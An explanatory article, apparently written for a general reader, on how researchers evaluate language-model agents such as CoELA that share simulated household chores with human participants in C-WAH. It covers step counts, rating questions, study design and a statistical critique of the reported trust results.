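# How people rate and work with language-model agents in simulated household tasks

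## How a person is paired with an agent in a simulated household

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decide what to do next. An embodied agent acts through a body, which can be a robot but in research is often a character in a simulated home. Since 2023, several research groups have built embodied agents that share household chores with a partner, and some have invited people to be the partner. The participant and the agent do a chore together on a screen, such as setting a table or filling a fridge, and the researchers count how many steps of simulated time it takes. The participant then rates the agent on qualities such as communication, helpfulness and trustworthiness, usually on a scale from 1 to 7.

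These studies usually have few participants, often eight or twelve. Much of the work uses one environment, Communicative Watch-And-Help (C-WAH). Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) created C-WAH and used it to test their own language-model agent, CoELA, in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*. It adapts a challenge for helper agents from *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) and lets the characters send each other messages. Other groups have since tested their own agents in C-WAH. Its rules determine what a participant can see and do, and therefore how to interpret the studies' results.

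### The home and its rules

C-WAH is a simulated home with several rooms and two characters, Alice and Bob. Both know the goal from the start. The goal consists of three to five sub-goals, each of which is to put an object in a certain place, and the pair has 250 steps to complete them all. A step is one unit of simulated time, in which each character moves, handles an object or sends a message. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, count a run as a failure if any sub-goal is unfinished when the steps run out.

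The test set has ten tasks, two from each of five activities. Each task takes its sub-goals from the list of objects for its activity.

| Activity (two test tasks each) | Destination | Objects that a goal can include |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a dinner table | On the dinner table | Forks, plates |
| Wash dishes | In the dishwasher | Forks, plates |
| Prepare afternoon tea | On the coffee table | Apples, cupcakes, juice, puddings, wine |
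| Put groceries away | In the fridge | The afternoon tea items, pancakes, pound cakes |
| Prepare a meal | On the dinner table | The grocery items, a coffee pot |

One example of a complete goal, from *REVECA* (Seo, Noh and colleagues, 2024), is to find one pudding, one juice, one apple and two cupcakes and put them on the coffee table. As in *Watch-And-Help*, goals specify kinds of object, so any two cupcakes count.

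Finding objects is the hard part of the chores, which are otherwise simple. A character sees the objects in its own room, except those inside closed containers such as fridges, microwaves and cabinets, which it has to open first. It sees its partner only when they are in the same room. In *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), which also uses C-WAH, a character's observations include the objects in its partner's hands only when those objects are visible. An agent can receive its observations either as a written list of objects with their locations and states, which researchers call symbolic observation, or as camera images.

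A character can take eight actions: walk towards a room or an object, turn left by 30 degrees, turn right by 30 degrees, grasp an object, open a container, close a container, put down what it is holding, and send a message. It must stand close to the target to grasp, open, close or put. According to the instructions Zhang and colleagues wrote for CoELA, a character can hold two objects at a time. One character therefore needs at least three trips to bring five objects to a table, while two characters can bring four of the five on their first trip.

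Sending a message takes one step, during which the sender stands still while the partner carries on. A message can hold at most 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. According to the appendix of *Watch-And-Help*, a character in the underlying simulator covers at most one metre per step, so sending a message takes about as long as walking a metre. A message that spares Bob a trip to an empty bedroom saves several steps, but every message that changes nothing delays the sender by a step.

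### A decision problem with nobody in charge

Computer scientists call this kind of situation a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. It is a decision process because the characters make a series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. It is partially observable because neither character sees the whole home. It is decentralised because each character chooses for itself, with no central controller to combine their views and give orders. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the home's present state and the actions taken in it, not on how the home got into that state.

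The formal version that Zhang and colleagues use has *n* characters and a set *S* of possible states of the home. Each character *i* has a set *A*ᵢ of physical and communication actions, and a set *O*ᵢ of observations that consists of what it senses and the messages it receives. A transition rule *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) gives the probability that the characters' joint action *a* turns state *s* into state *s*′. The formal version also includes the goal, a shared team reward, a cost for each action, and a horizon *h*, which in C-WAH is the 250-step limit.

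Seo and colleagues (2026) use the equation *a* = π(*h*) to describe how a character chooses an action. The character's policy π picks an action *a* based on the history *h*, which is everything the character has observed so far, including messages. The equation does not include the true state of the home. In their formulation, messages also arrive one step late, so when Alice reads that Bob is in the living room, he may already have left.

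Zhang and colleagues reproduce in full a moment from one run, in which the goal is to put one wine, one pancake, one pound cake, one juice and one apple on the kitchen table. Alice is in the kitchen with empty hands. She can see an apple and nine unchecked containers and appliances. She also knows of an unopened cabinet in the bathroom, and she has not explored the living room or the bedroom. In his last message, Bob said he was in the living room and promised to look in the bathroom and bedroom next, but he is now in the kitchen holding an apple.

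CoELA's language model received this situation and a list of 14 possible actions as text, and chose to check the next kitchen cabinet. Picking up the apple in plain view would have wasted effort, because the goal called for only one apple and Bob already had one. Alice could know this because Bob had told her he had found an apple and then walked in carrying it. If he had picked one up in the bedroom without telling her, she could not have known.

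### A person takes Alice's place

In a human study, a participant controls one of the two characters and works with the other, an AI-controlled character called the partner agent. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the participant controlled Alice and the partner agent was Bob. Participants had the same observations and actions as an agent. They clicked on visible objects and selected what to do with them, moved between rooms in the same way, and wrote to Bob in a chat box. Each participant first went through a tutorial and a few pilot trials to get used to the interface. A trial is one run of one task, which ends when the pair completes the task or runs out of time.

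The basic design of the interface comes from *Watch-And-Help*. Puig and colleagues built a web page on which participants clicked an object or a room, chose an action such as "open" from a menu, and moved and turned with the arrow keys. Participants saw the exact goal and were told to finish as fast as possible. The person and the agent acted at the same time. In the later REVECA study, participants picked their actions from a ready-made list. In the *GOMA* (2024) study, 12 participants used an online interface with a chat box in VirtualHome, the household simulator that underlies C-WAH.

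Practice matters because a newcomer who opens the wrong cabinet in a confusing menu loses steps, and those steps count against the agent they are paired with. Letting people practise alone is one way to separate their mistakes with the controls from the agent's performance. In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026), a study of a colour-matching game with 27 participants, the practice level contained no AI agents, so people could learn the controls and try out the tools before they formed an opinion of their partner.

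Giving the person an agent's view of the home keeps the comparison fair. A participant who could see the whole home from above would find the plates at once, and the team would finish quickly whatever the partner did. But the participant has to work in an unnatural way. In C-WAH, participants choose from menus and stop work to speak, whereas people in a real kitchen point, glance, overhear a drawer opening and talk while their hands are full.

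C-WAH also has no actions that require two characters at once, such as carrying a table. *EMIP* (2026) describes a newer platform in which several characters, under human or AI control, can move one object together and have to match each other's direction and timing. Researchers can also change the speed of that simulation and record sessions to study later. Partners in the C-WAH studies work together more loosely, dividing up a search and trying not to repeat each other's work.

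### Average steps and efficiency improvement

The main measure of performance in C-WAH is average steps, the mean number of steps taken to finish the task, where fewer is better. To compare two arrangements, Zhang and colleagues calculate an efficiency improvement, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the larger one.

Their runs without people provide an example. A conventional planning program, which searches through possible plans without a language model, needed 111 steps on average when it did the tasks alone with symbolic observation. Two CoELA agents working together needed 57. The calculation is:

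(111 − 57) / 111 = 54 / 111 ≈ 0.49

The pair finished in 57 steps, about half the time the planner took alone (an improvement of 49%). But the two characters had 114 turns between them, almost exactly as many as the planner used alone.

The 49% also combines the effects of adding a second character and changing the program. Two copies of the conventional planner working together took 75 steps, which helps to separate these effects. On these figures, adding the second character saved 36 steps, and switching both characters to CoELA saved another 18. The second saving is less certain than the first because the researchers averaged the planner's results over five runs but could afford only one run of CoELA.

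Step counts are safer to compare than percentages, which different papers calculate differently. Puig and colleagues report a "speedup", which divides the time alone by the time together and subtracts one. By that formula, the same two averages give 111/57 − 1, or a speedup of 95%. This figure is higher because it divides the steps saved by the time together instead of the time alone. Even within one paper, the percentages may not exactly match the averages. When the conventional planner worked with one CoELA agent, the pair took 59 steps, a 47% reduction from 111, but Zhang and colleagues report 45%. They may have calculated a percentage for each task and then averaged the percentages, which generally gives a slightly different result from comparing the two averages.

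### What steps leave out

The first omission is thinking time, because the step count does not rise while a language model works out its next move. Seo and colleagues (2024) found that REVECA took 5.3 seconds to judge which objects were relevant, 8.1 seconds to plan and 6.2 seconds to check whether a plan was still valid. When they switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, each of these times fell below one second, but average steps in runs without people rose from 44.2 to 48.9. The slower version is better by step count, but someone who repeatedly has to wait eight seconds for a plan might well prefer the faster one.

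Other agents take even longer. *Collaborative Tree Search for Enhancing Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* reports that its agent, CoTS, takes 26.8 seconds each time it updates its plan. An agent could reduce its step count by thinking longer, but become too slow for a person to work with.

The step count also omits the participant's effort. Reading a long message, interpreting the agent's request and composing a reply all take attention, but the count includes only one step, for sending the reply, whether the reply carefully sets out a division of labour or just says "ok".

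Step counts also don't show whether the participant or the agent did the harder work. Suppose two teams each finish in 60 steps and so get the same score. In one, the agent searches three rooms, finds everything and tells the participant where to go. In the other, the participant does all the searching while the agent carries a single fork to the table. Some researchers add a second measure. For example, Seo and colleagues (2024) report the average distance travelled, which captures needless walking but doesn't show who found the objects.

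Finally, step counts can hide differences between teams that reach the step limit. If researchers record every failed run as 250 steps, a team that placed four of five objects gets the same result as a team that placed none. Puig and colleagues report the success rate separately from the speedup, which at least shows how often teams failed. In a second environment, where the characters carry objects to a bed, Zhang and colleagues measure the fraction of sub-goals completed, which gives partial credit for unfinished runs, whereas the average number of steps they report for C-WAH does not.

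### Ratings and the design of a study

Researchers can fill some of these gaps by asking the participants. A rating item, which many papers call a Likert item, is a single question or statement that a person answers on a numbered scale. In the 2026 study by Seo and colleagues, participants rated whether they felt a sense of trust with the agent, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). A high rating can be unfavorable, as with the item in *GOMA* that the assistant communicates more than necessary.

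A single questionnaire item is an unreliable measure of a concept as broad as trust. A participant may misread the question, or take "trust" to mean competence when the researcher meant honesty. A multi-item scale asks several questions about the same concept and combines the answers into one score, so misreading one question affects the result less. Researchers can also check whether the answers agree with each other. Few studies of household agents use many items per concept. The questionnaire in *CollabBench* (2026) had two items on helpfulness, two on trust and one on empathy, each rated on a five-point scale instead of a seven-point one.

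People also use rating scales differently. A generous participant may give a mediocre agent a 6, while a strict one may give an excellent agent a 5. If each of them rated only one agent, the mediocre agent would appear better. In a within-subject design, each participant tries every condition, meaning every version of the partner agent or set-up that the study compares. Researchers can then compare the generous participant's 6 with the same person's 7 for a better agent. This helps a lot when a panel has only eight or twelve members.

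In this design, each participant goes through several conditions, and their order can affect the results. By the third condition, a participant may have become faster with the menus, grown bored, or learned where the forks tend to be. Researchers can vary the order between participants so that no agent always comes last.

Step counts are objective and easy to collect, but they can miss differences that ratings show. In the 2026 study by Seo and colleagues, twelve participants worked with PCE, an agent that chooses when to send messages, and with a version of it that could not send any. The averages were close, at 72.4 steps with messages and 75.7 without, but participants rated the version with messages significantly higher for trust and for acting in line with their intentions. One participant said of the version without messages that "it did not feel like collaboration".

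Under the rules of C-WAH, a participant searching the kitchen cannot see Bob searching the bedroom. She knows about his work only from his messages and from the objects that turn up on the table, so an agent that reports its progress well may be rated more helpful than one that does the same work in silence. Good reporting is arguably part of being helpful for an agent meant to work with people. But the rating cannot separate the work from the reporting, so the step count is a useful check on whether the work got done.

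## Watch-And-Help and the origin of the rating questions

When Zhang and colleagues tested CoELA with people, they adapted their rating questions from *Watch-And-Help*. In that earlier experiment, people worked with helpers that had no language model and could not talk. The helpers did not know the goal, so they had to work out what the person wanted before they could help.

### One demonstration, then a different home

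In the challenge's Watch stage, the helper, Bob, watches once as Alice does a chore by herself, such as setting a table. In the Help stage, the two are in a different apartment with the objects in new places, and Alice has the same goal. Bob has to help her finish in as few steps as possible. Nobody tells him the goal, and he cannot ask Alice because the two cannot exchange messages.

The researchers trained a neural network to estimate, from the demonstration, how many times each of 30 possible conditions, such as a plate on the dinner table, appears in Alice's goal. They tested it on 100 tasks with combinations of conditions that were not in its training data. Of the conditions it predicted, 85% were correct, and it found 96% of the conditions in Alice's goal, so its typical mistake was adding a condition that was not in her goal. With only the final scene instead of the whole demonstration,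 the figures fell to 79% and 75%.

In most runs, a program played Alice. It was given the goal, kept an estimate of where unseen objects might be, and replanned at every step. To check that it was a reasonable stand-in for a person, the researchers showed eight people 15 recordings each and asked how far they agreed that the character behaved like a human. The program averaged 3.38 out of 5 and real people averaged 3.72, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some viewers noticed that the program occasionally searched the rooms in an odd order.

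### Helpers that got in the way

The most effective helpers used planning. The planner helper ran nearly the same program as the simulated Alice. It searched for a good order for the sub-goals, then worked backwards from the next one to an action it could take now. The hybrid helper worked backwards too, but chose its next sub-goal with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. A third helper, trained entirely by reinforcement learning, usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it in the right place, and it did no better than a helper that acted at random.

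To test how much a wrong guess about the goal hurts performance, the researchers also gave the planner a goal chosen at random. This random-goal helper was competent but often undid what Alice had just done. Their goals conflicted in 40% of runs, and in 65% of runs with groceries or meals. The rate was probably higher for food because food can go to three places in the challenge (the fridge, the dinner table and the coffee table), whereas plates and glasses can go to only two.

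Partly wrong guesses also lowered Alice's completion rate. In a harder test set, each goal combined two activities, such as putting groceries away and washing dishes, and the network found only 64% of Alice's conditions. The simulated Alice finished 95.4% of these tasks within 250 steps when working alone, but only 88.6% with the planner helper. The pair still had an average speedup of 21%, so the speedup alone would have made the helper look like an improvement.

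A helper could also get in the way while pursuing the right goal. Bob sometimes blocked Alice's path because the planners did not predict her exact route. In an example from the *Watch-And-Help* slides, Alice returns to a cabinet for an apple that Bob has already taken. But Bob could also help by accident. When he opened a cabinet, Alice could see what was inside, which is the main reason even a helper that acted at random sometimes saved her time.

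### Twelve people and ninety trials

The researchers first measured how fast people were without help. Six people controlled Alice and did 30 tasks alone. Two people did each task, and the average of their step counts was the baseline for that task. The people were slightly faster than the simulated Alice, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

Twelve people then did the same 30 tasks with a helper, in 90 trials comparing the planner, the hybrid and the random-goal helper. Each person did seven or eight trials, at least two with each helper. The random-goal helper had the same wrong goals as with the simulated Alice, which kept that comparison fair.

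Besides the success rate and the speedup, the researchers calculated a score that combines them. A team gets 1 point for completing the task and loses 0.004 points for every step. Finishing in 100 steps scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and running out of time after 250 steps scores −1.

After each trial, participants rated the helper from 1 to 7 on three questions, with descriptions for the lowest, middle and highest ratings:

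| Question | 1 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the agent knew about the true goal | No knowledge | Some knowledge | Perfect knowledge |
| How helpful the participant found the agent | Hurting | Neutral | Very helpful |
| Whether the participant would trust the agent to do its job | No trust | Neutral | Full trust |

*Watch-And-Help* describes these criteria as common in earlier work and cites Hoffman's *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2019). Hoffman wanted to measure how smoothly a person and a robot work together, as well as how efficiently. The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires, lists eight statements from Hoffman's scale in *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024). They include statements that the robot was untrustworthy and that it made an important contribution to the team's success. None of the eight is about whether the robot knew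 the person's goal.

The catalogue rates the development of Hoffman's scale at only 46%, because it meets six of 13 guidelines. The development process lacked, for example, a statistical test of how the statements group together. Hoffman did report a measure of reliability, but it applies to the original scale, not to three single questions with new wording.

### Ratings that agreed with the step counts

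The three helpers ranked in the same order with real people as with the simulated Alice, and the random-goal helper did worst. The participants' ratings were consistent with the objective results, including how fast each helper was.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. One of the three helpers was designed to pursue the wrong goal, so low ratings for it were to be expected. For the other two, the planner and the hybrid, the researchers charted average ratings but did not report a statistical test, so it is unclear whether people reliably noticed a difference. Participants also gave their ratings just after seeing how the trial ended, and someone who had just run out of time might mark the helper down on all three questions, whatever the cause.

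Teams with the random-goal helper completed more tasks when a real person was in charge than when the simulated Alice was, and their combined scores were significantly higher (p = 0.03). In one trial, Bob wrongly believed that a wine glass belonged in the dishwasher, while Alice needed it on the dinner table. The simulated Alice got stuck in a loop with him, each moving the glass back. The real participant put everything else on the table first and the glass last, which completed the task before Bob could take the glass away again.

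A team's success can therefore reflect how well the person works around a bad helper. The helpfulness rating is useful here because its lowest point is "hurting", so a participant who finished the task can still report that Bob made it harder.

Puig's doctoral thesis, *VirtualHome*, which covers this work, concludes that tests with simulated humans indicate how well an agent will help real ones. The ranking of the helpers supports that, but the simulation underestimated the random-goal helper because the simulated Alice could not adapt to it. For the planner and the hybrid, the differences between real and simulated partners were not significant (p = 0.1 and p = 0.62). With 30 tasks, this doesn't rule out a moderate difference, especially for the planner.

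### NOPA and goals inferred during the task

A home assistant will rarely get to watch a full demonstration before it has to help. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removed the Watch stage. Its helper starts without knowing the goal and has to infer it while the person is already working. Like the earlier helpers, it has no language model and cannot talk.

NOPA uses a neural network to propose 20 goals, based on how the home has changed since the start. For each goal, a planner predicts what the person would do over the next 15 steps. If the person does something else, NOPA discards that proposal. It draws 20 new proposals when none are left or the 15 steps are over.

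In one run, the goal was to set the kitchen table for three. At step 2 the main character, played by a program, walked towards the dishwasher, and NOPA dropped the goals that involved nearby apples and salmon. At step 8 the character took out a fork, which made it very likely that the goal was to set a table. NOPA, which had stood still until then, went to fetch a plate without yet knowing which table it was for. Two steps later the character walked to the kitchen table, which showed that the plate belonged there.

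To decide whether an errand is worthwhile, NOPA calculates a value for it:

*V* = *p* × max(*L*ₘ − *L*ₕ, 0) − *L*ₕ − penalty

Here *p* is the share of the 20 proposals in which the errand is useful, *L*ₘ is the number of steps the person would need to get it done, and *L*ₕ is the number the helper would need. The penalty is for disturbing the home. Suppose the person would need 30 steps to get a plate to the table and the helper would need 12. If 15 of the 20 proposals include the plate, the value before the penalty is 0.75 × 18 − 12 = 1.5. If only ten do, it is 0.5 × 18 − 12 = −3, and the errand is not worth doing.

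This calculation makes NOPA more cautious than the earlier helpers. When it is unsure which table the plates are for, it can hand them to the person instead of guessing. If it has picked up a fork that turns out to be unnecessary, it puts the fork back. A version that did not return objects was only slightly slower, but it caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home.

The human test had ten participants who had never used the system, and 40 trials on ten tasks. In each trial, a participant worked alone or with one of three helpers, without knowing which. The helpers were a planner with a random goal, a planner that always acted on the single most likely goal, and NOPA. The ranking was again the same with people as with a simulated partner. NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.40), but with only ten tasks, only a large difference would have been detectable.

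The total of 40 trials suggests one per task with each helper and one per task working alone. If so, the baseline for each task came from a single person, whereas *Watch-And-Help* averaged two. The speedups in the two studies are also not comparable, because both characters in NOPA's version can see the state of the whole home and so don't need to search, which takes up much of the time in *Watch-And-Help*.

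Puig and colleagues reported only the speedup for the human test, not ratings. Ratings would have been useful because people might disagree about NOPA's caution, and the speedup does not measure how they feel about it. A participant might appreciate a helper that waits until it understands what she is doing, or be annoyed that it stands in the kitchen for the first eight steps while she works.

### When the partner knows the goal and can talk

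In C-WAH, Bob knows the goal and can talk, so asking how much he knew about it would be pointless. Zhang and colleagues replaced that question with one about how effective the communication was, and kept the questions about helpfulness and trust. The older question still appears in research on working with AI. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants rated, among other things, whether the AI had understood its partner.

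The new question suits agents that talk, but its answers are harder to check. In *Watch-And-Help*, the researchers knew both Alice's goal and Bob's, so they could tell whether a participant who gave him a 7 for knowledge was right. There is no equivalent record of whether communication was effective. Researchers can count and read the messages, but a participant who gives Bob a 6 may mean that he told her where the plates were, did what she asked, or replied politely.

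## CoELA with eight people and eighty trials

Zhang and colleagues first used the question about communication in a study with eight people, who did chores with CoELA, with a version of CoELA that could not communicate, with a conventional planner, and alone. On average, they rated their trust in CoELA at 6.3 out of 7 when it could communicate and 4.7 when it could not. The details of this small study matter for much of the later work because other groups reused its three rating questions and adopted CoELA as a baseline.

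Zhang and colleagues published the work in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They conclude in the abstract that CoELA, when it communicates in natural language, can earn more trust from people and cooperate with them more effectively.

### How CoELA chooses whether to send a message

CoELA consists of several modules built around a language model, known as the backbone model. In this study, the backbone model was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest.

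CoELA begins each round by observing what it can see and updating its memory, which holds a map of the home, progress towards the goal, what CoELA is carrying and where it last saw its partner. This information can be out of date. If the participant takes a plate from the kitchen while Bob is in the bedroom, his memory will still show the plate in the kitchen until he looks again or she tells him. The memory also keeps only recent plans and messages. *General Response to All Reviewers*, Zhang and colleagues' reply to the reviewers of an earlier submission, gives the limits for a second environment as ten plans and three messages. If C-WAH had the same limits, a participant's request could drop out of Bob's memory after three more messages.

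Next, GPT-4 drafts a message. Its prompt contains the goal, the situation, the recent actions, the conversation so far and an instruction to be accurate, helpful and brief. The researchers wrote the first two lines of every conversation, so some of CoELA's considerate manner was scripted. In those lines, Alice and Bob promise to report what they find and to ask for help when they need it.

The drafted message then joins a list of possible actions, and GPT-4 picks one. Sending a message takes a step that could otherwise be used to open a cabinet or walk to another room. In the kitchen scene described earlier, the first of the 14 options was a drafted message asking Bob to put his apple on the table and check the bedroom. GPT-4 chose to open a cabinet instead, so Bob never received the message. In another run, Bob found a plate, the last object the pair needed, and picked it up without announcing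 it. The researchers saw people do the same in that task.

Ordinary code turns the chosen action into individual moves. Zhang and colleagues also tried letting the language model control every move directly, which would have required 20 times as many requests to the model. They used ChatGPT for this test because it was cheaper, and the agent struggled to finish any task.

CoELA's performance depends on its language model and its prompts. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 with ChatGPT in the normal version of CoELA, two agents working together took an average of 80 steps instead of 57. ChatGPT made more mistakes about the home and the partner, and it sent more messages, most of them useless. *Improving Cooperation in Collaborative Embodied AI* (2025) reports that rewritten prompts cut CoELA's steps by 8% to 13% with four other language models. The participants' ratings therefore apply to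 one set of prompts and one model, which is now several generations old.

### Four conditions and ten trials per person

Bob was one of three partner agents:

- CoELA, which could send and answer messages in ordinary English.
- CoELA with communication switched off.
- A planner adapted from the strongest helper in *Watch-And-Help*.

In the fourth condition, the participant worked alone.

The researchers gave the planner three kinds of template message so that it could communicate too. It reported each object it put in place, announced its next sub-goal whenever that changed, and listed what it had found when it entered a new room. The templates used the simulator's own labels, so a participant might read that Bob now wanted to put "cutleryfork <369>" in "dishwasher <104>". Another planner could extract and use these facts immediately, but a person had to work out which fork was number 369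 or ignore the number.

At least two people did each of the ten tasks in each of the four conditions, which accounts for the 80 trials (10 tasks × 4 conditions × 2 people), or ten for each of the eight participants. Each condition had about 20 trials, and participants had a partner to rate after about 60 of the 80 trials.

*General Response to All Reviewers* states that each participant did the same number of trials in every condition, but ten trials do not divide evenly among four conditions. The most even split is three trials in two of the conditions and two in the others. This small discrepancy makes it harder to reconstruct how many trials each participant did in each condition.

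A participant would have needed 40 trials to do every task in every condition. With only ten, she might have put forks in the dishwasher with one version of Bob and looked for wine, juice and cupcakes with another. Participants rated more than one agent, so the study has the main advantage of a within-subject design, but a participant might also have rated two agents differently because one task was more annoying than the other.

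The conditions also limit what the study can establish about natural language. Comparing CoELA with its silent version tests whether communication helps at all. The comparison with the planner tests natural language against templates, but the two agents also choose their actions differently, and only CoELA can hold a conversation. Isolating the effect of natural language would have required another condition, such as CoELA restricted to the planner's templates. The 1.6-point gap in trust therefore supports communicating over staying silent, but the case for natural language over templates is weaker.

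### Losing messages cost more with a person

Participants finished in fewer steps with CoELA than with the planner, and they needed more steps when CoELA could not communicate. Zhang and colleagues show the averages in a chart and describe the differences in words, but they do not report a statistical test. With about 20 trials per condition, a few unlucky searches could shift an average noticeably.

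The researchers found no significant improvement when they allowed two CoELA agents to communicate. Their other results without people are consistent with this. The planner could not exchange messages in those runs, but it and CoELA took only two more steps than two CoELA agents that could talk to each other.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of communicating efficiently when every message uses up a step. A useful message has to contain information the partner lacks and will need, and GPT-4 could not judge this reliably. Replies were also slow or missing. The researchers reviewed the agents' messages by hand and found 139 requests. The partner responded to 72% of them, after an average of 6.71 steps.

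A person may get more out of the same messages because she can take the lead. In one trial, a participant reported his progress to Bob and suggested how to divide up the home. Bob agreed and said what he would do next, and the two searched separate areas. The researchers chose this trial as an example of effective communication, so it does not show how often conversations went that well. They did not publish how many of the participants' requests Bob answered. In the later REVECA study, participants told Seo and colleagues that CoELA often sent status reports instead of addressing their questions.

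CoELA was also agreeable. Zhang and colleagues never saw two agents argue back and forth over a plan, and they suggest this comes from training language models to follow instructions. Dividing up the work is quick with an agreeable partner, but if a participant sent Bob to a room she had already searched, he might have gone without objecting.

Communication plausibly matters more with people than between AI agents, but the evidence is indirect. It had no significant effect between AI agents, and the difference seen with people was not tested. A proper test would compare how many steps messages saved in each setting and estimate the uncertainty in the difference.

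### What the three ratings asked

After each trial with a partner, the participant rated Bob from 1 to 7 on three questions. Each came with a follow-up that was meant to explain it:

| Rating | Main question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | How effective was your communication with Bob? | Did he understand your message and/or share useful information? |
| Helpfulness | How helpful was Bob? | Did he help you achieve the goal faster? |
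| Trust | How much do you trust Bob? | Would you feel safe doing the task with him, or prefer to do it alone? |

Survey researchers call a question double-barrelled if it asks about two things but allows only one answer. All three of these have that problem.

The communication question covers both understanding and sharing information. The planner was good at sharing information, since it reported every object it found, but poor at understanding, since it could not discuss a plan. If one participant gave it a 6 for its useful reports and another gave it a 2 for ignoring her suggestions, the average of 4 would reflect neither opinion. The question is also hard to answer for the silent version of CoELA, which did not communicate.

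The helpfulness question is about speed, which the step count already measures. If CoELA gets a higher rating and finishes in fewer steps, the two results partly measure the same thing. Participants were probably thinking about speed anyway, because the researchers had told them to finish as fast as possible. But they could only estimate how much time Bob had saved them, since they did not see how the same trial would have gone without him.

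Trust is the hardest of the three to interpret. *Watch-And-Help* asked participants whether they would trust the agent to do its job. Zhang and colleagues added feeling safe and preferring to work alone to that question. Safety has no obvious meaning in a simulated kitchen, where the worst outcome is a misplaced object. Someone can also trust a partner completely but prefer to work alone, perhaps because she enjoys it or doesn't want to read messages. Another person might expect Bob to make mistakes but still want him there because he can carry two more objects, and both people could answer 5.

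The silent version's average of 4.7 is above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not strongly distrust it on average. The gap between 4.7 and 6.3 could partly reflect how much people enjoyed having someone to talk to and partly how confident they were that Bob would do his share, but the two can't be separated using a single rating.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people cooperated better with CoELA because they trusted it more, but the study does not test that explanation. Messages that told participants where the plates were could have both reduced the number of steps and, separately, raised trust. Finishing quickly could also have raised the trust ratings.

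### How strong the evidence on trust is

The researchers compared the two average trust ratings with a t-test, which measures the difference between two averages relative to how much the individual values vary. The p-value was 0.0003, meaning that if people trusted the two versions equally and the test's assumptions held, a gap at least this large would appear in about three of every 10,000 studies.

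One of those assumptions is that the ratings are independent. Each version received about 20 trust ratings, but they came from the same eight people. A participant who dislikes silent partners will probably give the silent version a low rating every time, so her second rating adds little information. A t-test on all the individual ratings would treat them as if each came from a different person. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they tested the ratings this way or first combined each person's ratings.

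The safer approach is to calculate one difference per person. Suppose a participant rates CoELA 6 and 7 for trust, and rates the silent version 5, 4 and 5. Her averages are 6.5 and 4.67, so her difference is 1.83. Eight participants produce eight differences, however many trials each does.

Researchers can then use an exact signed-rank test. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring which version they favour, and adds up the ranks of those that favour the version with messages. If messages make no difference to trust, each person is as likely to lean one way as the other, like a coin toss. Eight coin tosses have 2⁸ = 256 possible outcomes, all equally likely. The strongest possible result is that all eight people lean the same way, which can happen in two of the 256 outcomes, one for each version. The smallest two-sided p-value is therefore:

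2 / 256 ≈ 0.0078

With eight participants, this test cannot give a p-value below 0.008, even if everyone gives CoELA a 7 and the silent version a 1. If only the participant with the smallest difference prefers the silent version, the p-value doubles to 0.016. The minimum is also 0.016 if one participant has no preference and the test leaves her out.

The published value is about 26 times smaller than this minimum. It could still be correct, because a t-test assumes that the differences follow a bell curve and uses their exact sizes, so it can produce a smaller p-value from the same eight differences. But the participants would have had to agree closely. For an average difference of 1.6 points, a t-test on eight people gives p = 0.0003 only if the standard deviation of their differences is about 0.7, which would mean that nearly all of them preferred the version with messages. Alternatively,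 the test may have treated repeated ratings as independent.

### When repeated ratings mislead

How much this matters depends on how the participants differ from each other. If some people are simply more generous, there is little harm, because their generosity cancels out in the difference. The problem arises when people differ in how much they prefer one version. The uncertainty in the average difference, which statisticians call its standard error, is roughly:

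√(*τ*² / *n* + 2*σ*² / (*n* × *m*))

*n* is the number of people, and *m* is the number of times each person rates each version. *σ* is how much one person's ratings of the same version vary, and *τ* is how much people differ in their preference between the versions. More trials per person increase *m*, which shrinks only the part that depends on *σ*. To reduce the part that depends on *τ*, researchers need more people.

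Two imaginary panels show the effect. In both panels, each of eight people rates each version 2.5 times on average, and the average difference is 1.6 points. One person's ratings of the same version have a standard deviation of 1 point, and all ratings of a version together have a standard deviation of 1.25 points. The panels differ only in where the rest of the variation comes from.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
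|---|---|---|
| How people differ | In generosity, but all have the same preference | In the strength of their preference (standard deviation 1.5), but not in generosity |
| p-value if all ratings count as independent | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| p-value from a t-test with one difference per person | 0.0015 | 0.04 |

A test that treats the ratings as independent gives the same result for both panels. In Panel A, everyone prefers the version with messages, and the evidence is strong whether or not the test treats the ratings as independent. In Panel B, about one person in eight would prefer the silent version, and the result only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05 when the test accounts for who gave each rating.

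Real participants probably differ in their preferences, since some people like to talk while they work and others find it distracting. But a gap of 1.6 points is large on a scale that spans six points, and it would be significant even in Panel B. In 2026, Seo and colleagues also found significantly higher trust in PCE when it could send messages. So the gap may well be real, although p = 0.0003 could make it look much more certain than it is.

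With three ratings and three partner agents, the researchers could have run nine tests between pairs of agents, and they reported this one. A common and cautious correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of tests. This raises 0.0003 to 0.0027, which is still small, but it raises the exact test's minimum from 0.0078 to 0.07, so that test could not give a significant result even if all eight people agreed.

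### The order of the trials and the choice of participants

Zhang and colleagues do not report the order in which participants went through the conditions. One reviewer of the earlier submission asked whether people might get better at collaborating during the study. *General Response to All Reviewers* replies that everyone practised first and then did the same number of trials in each condition.

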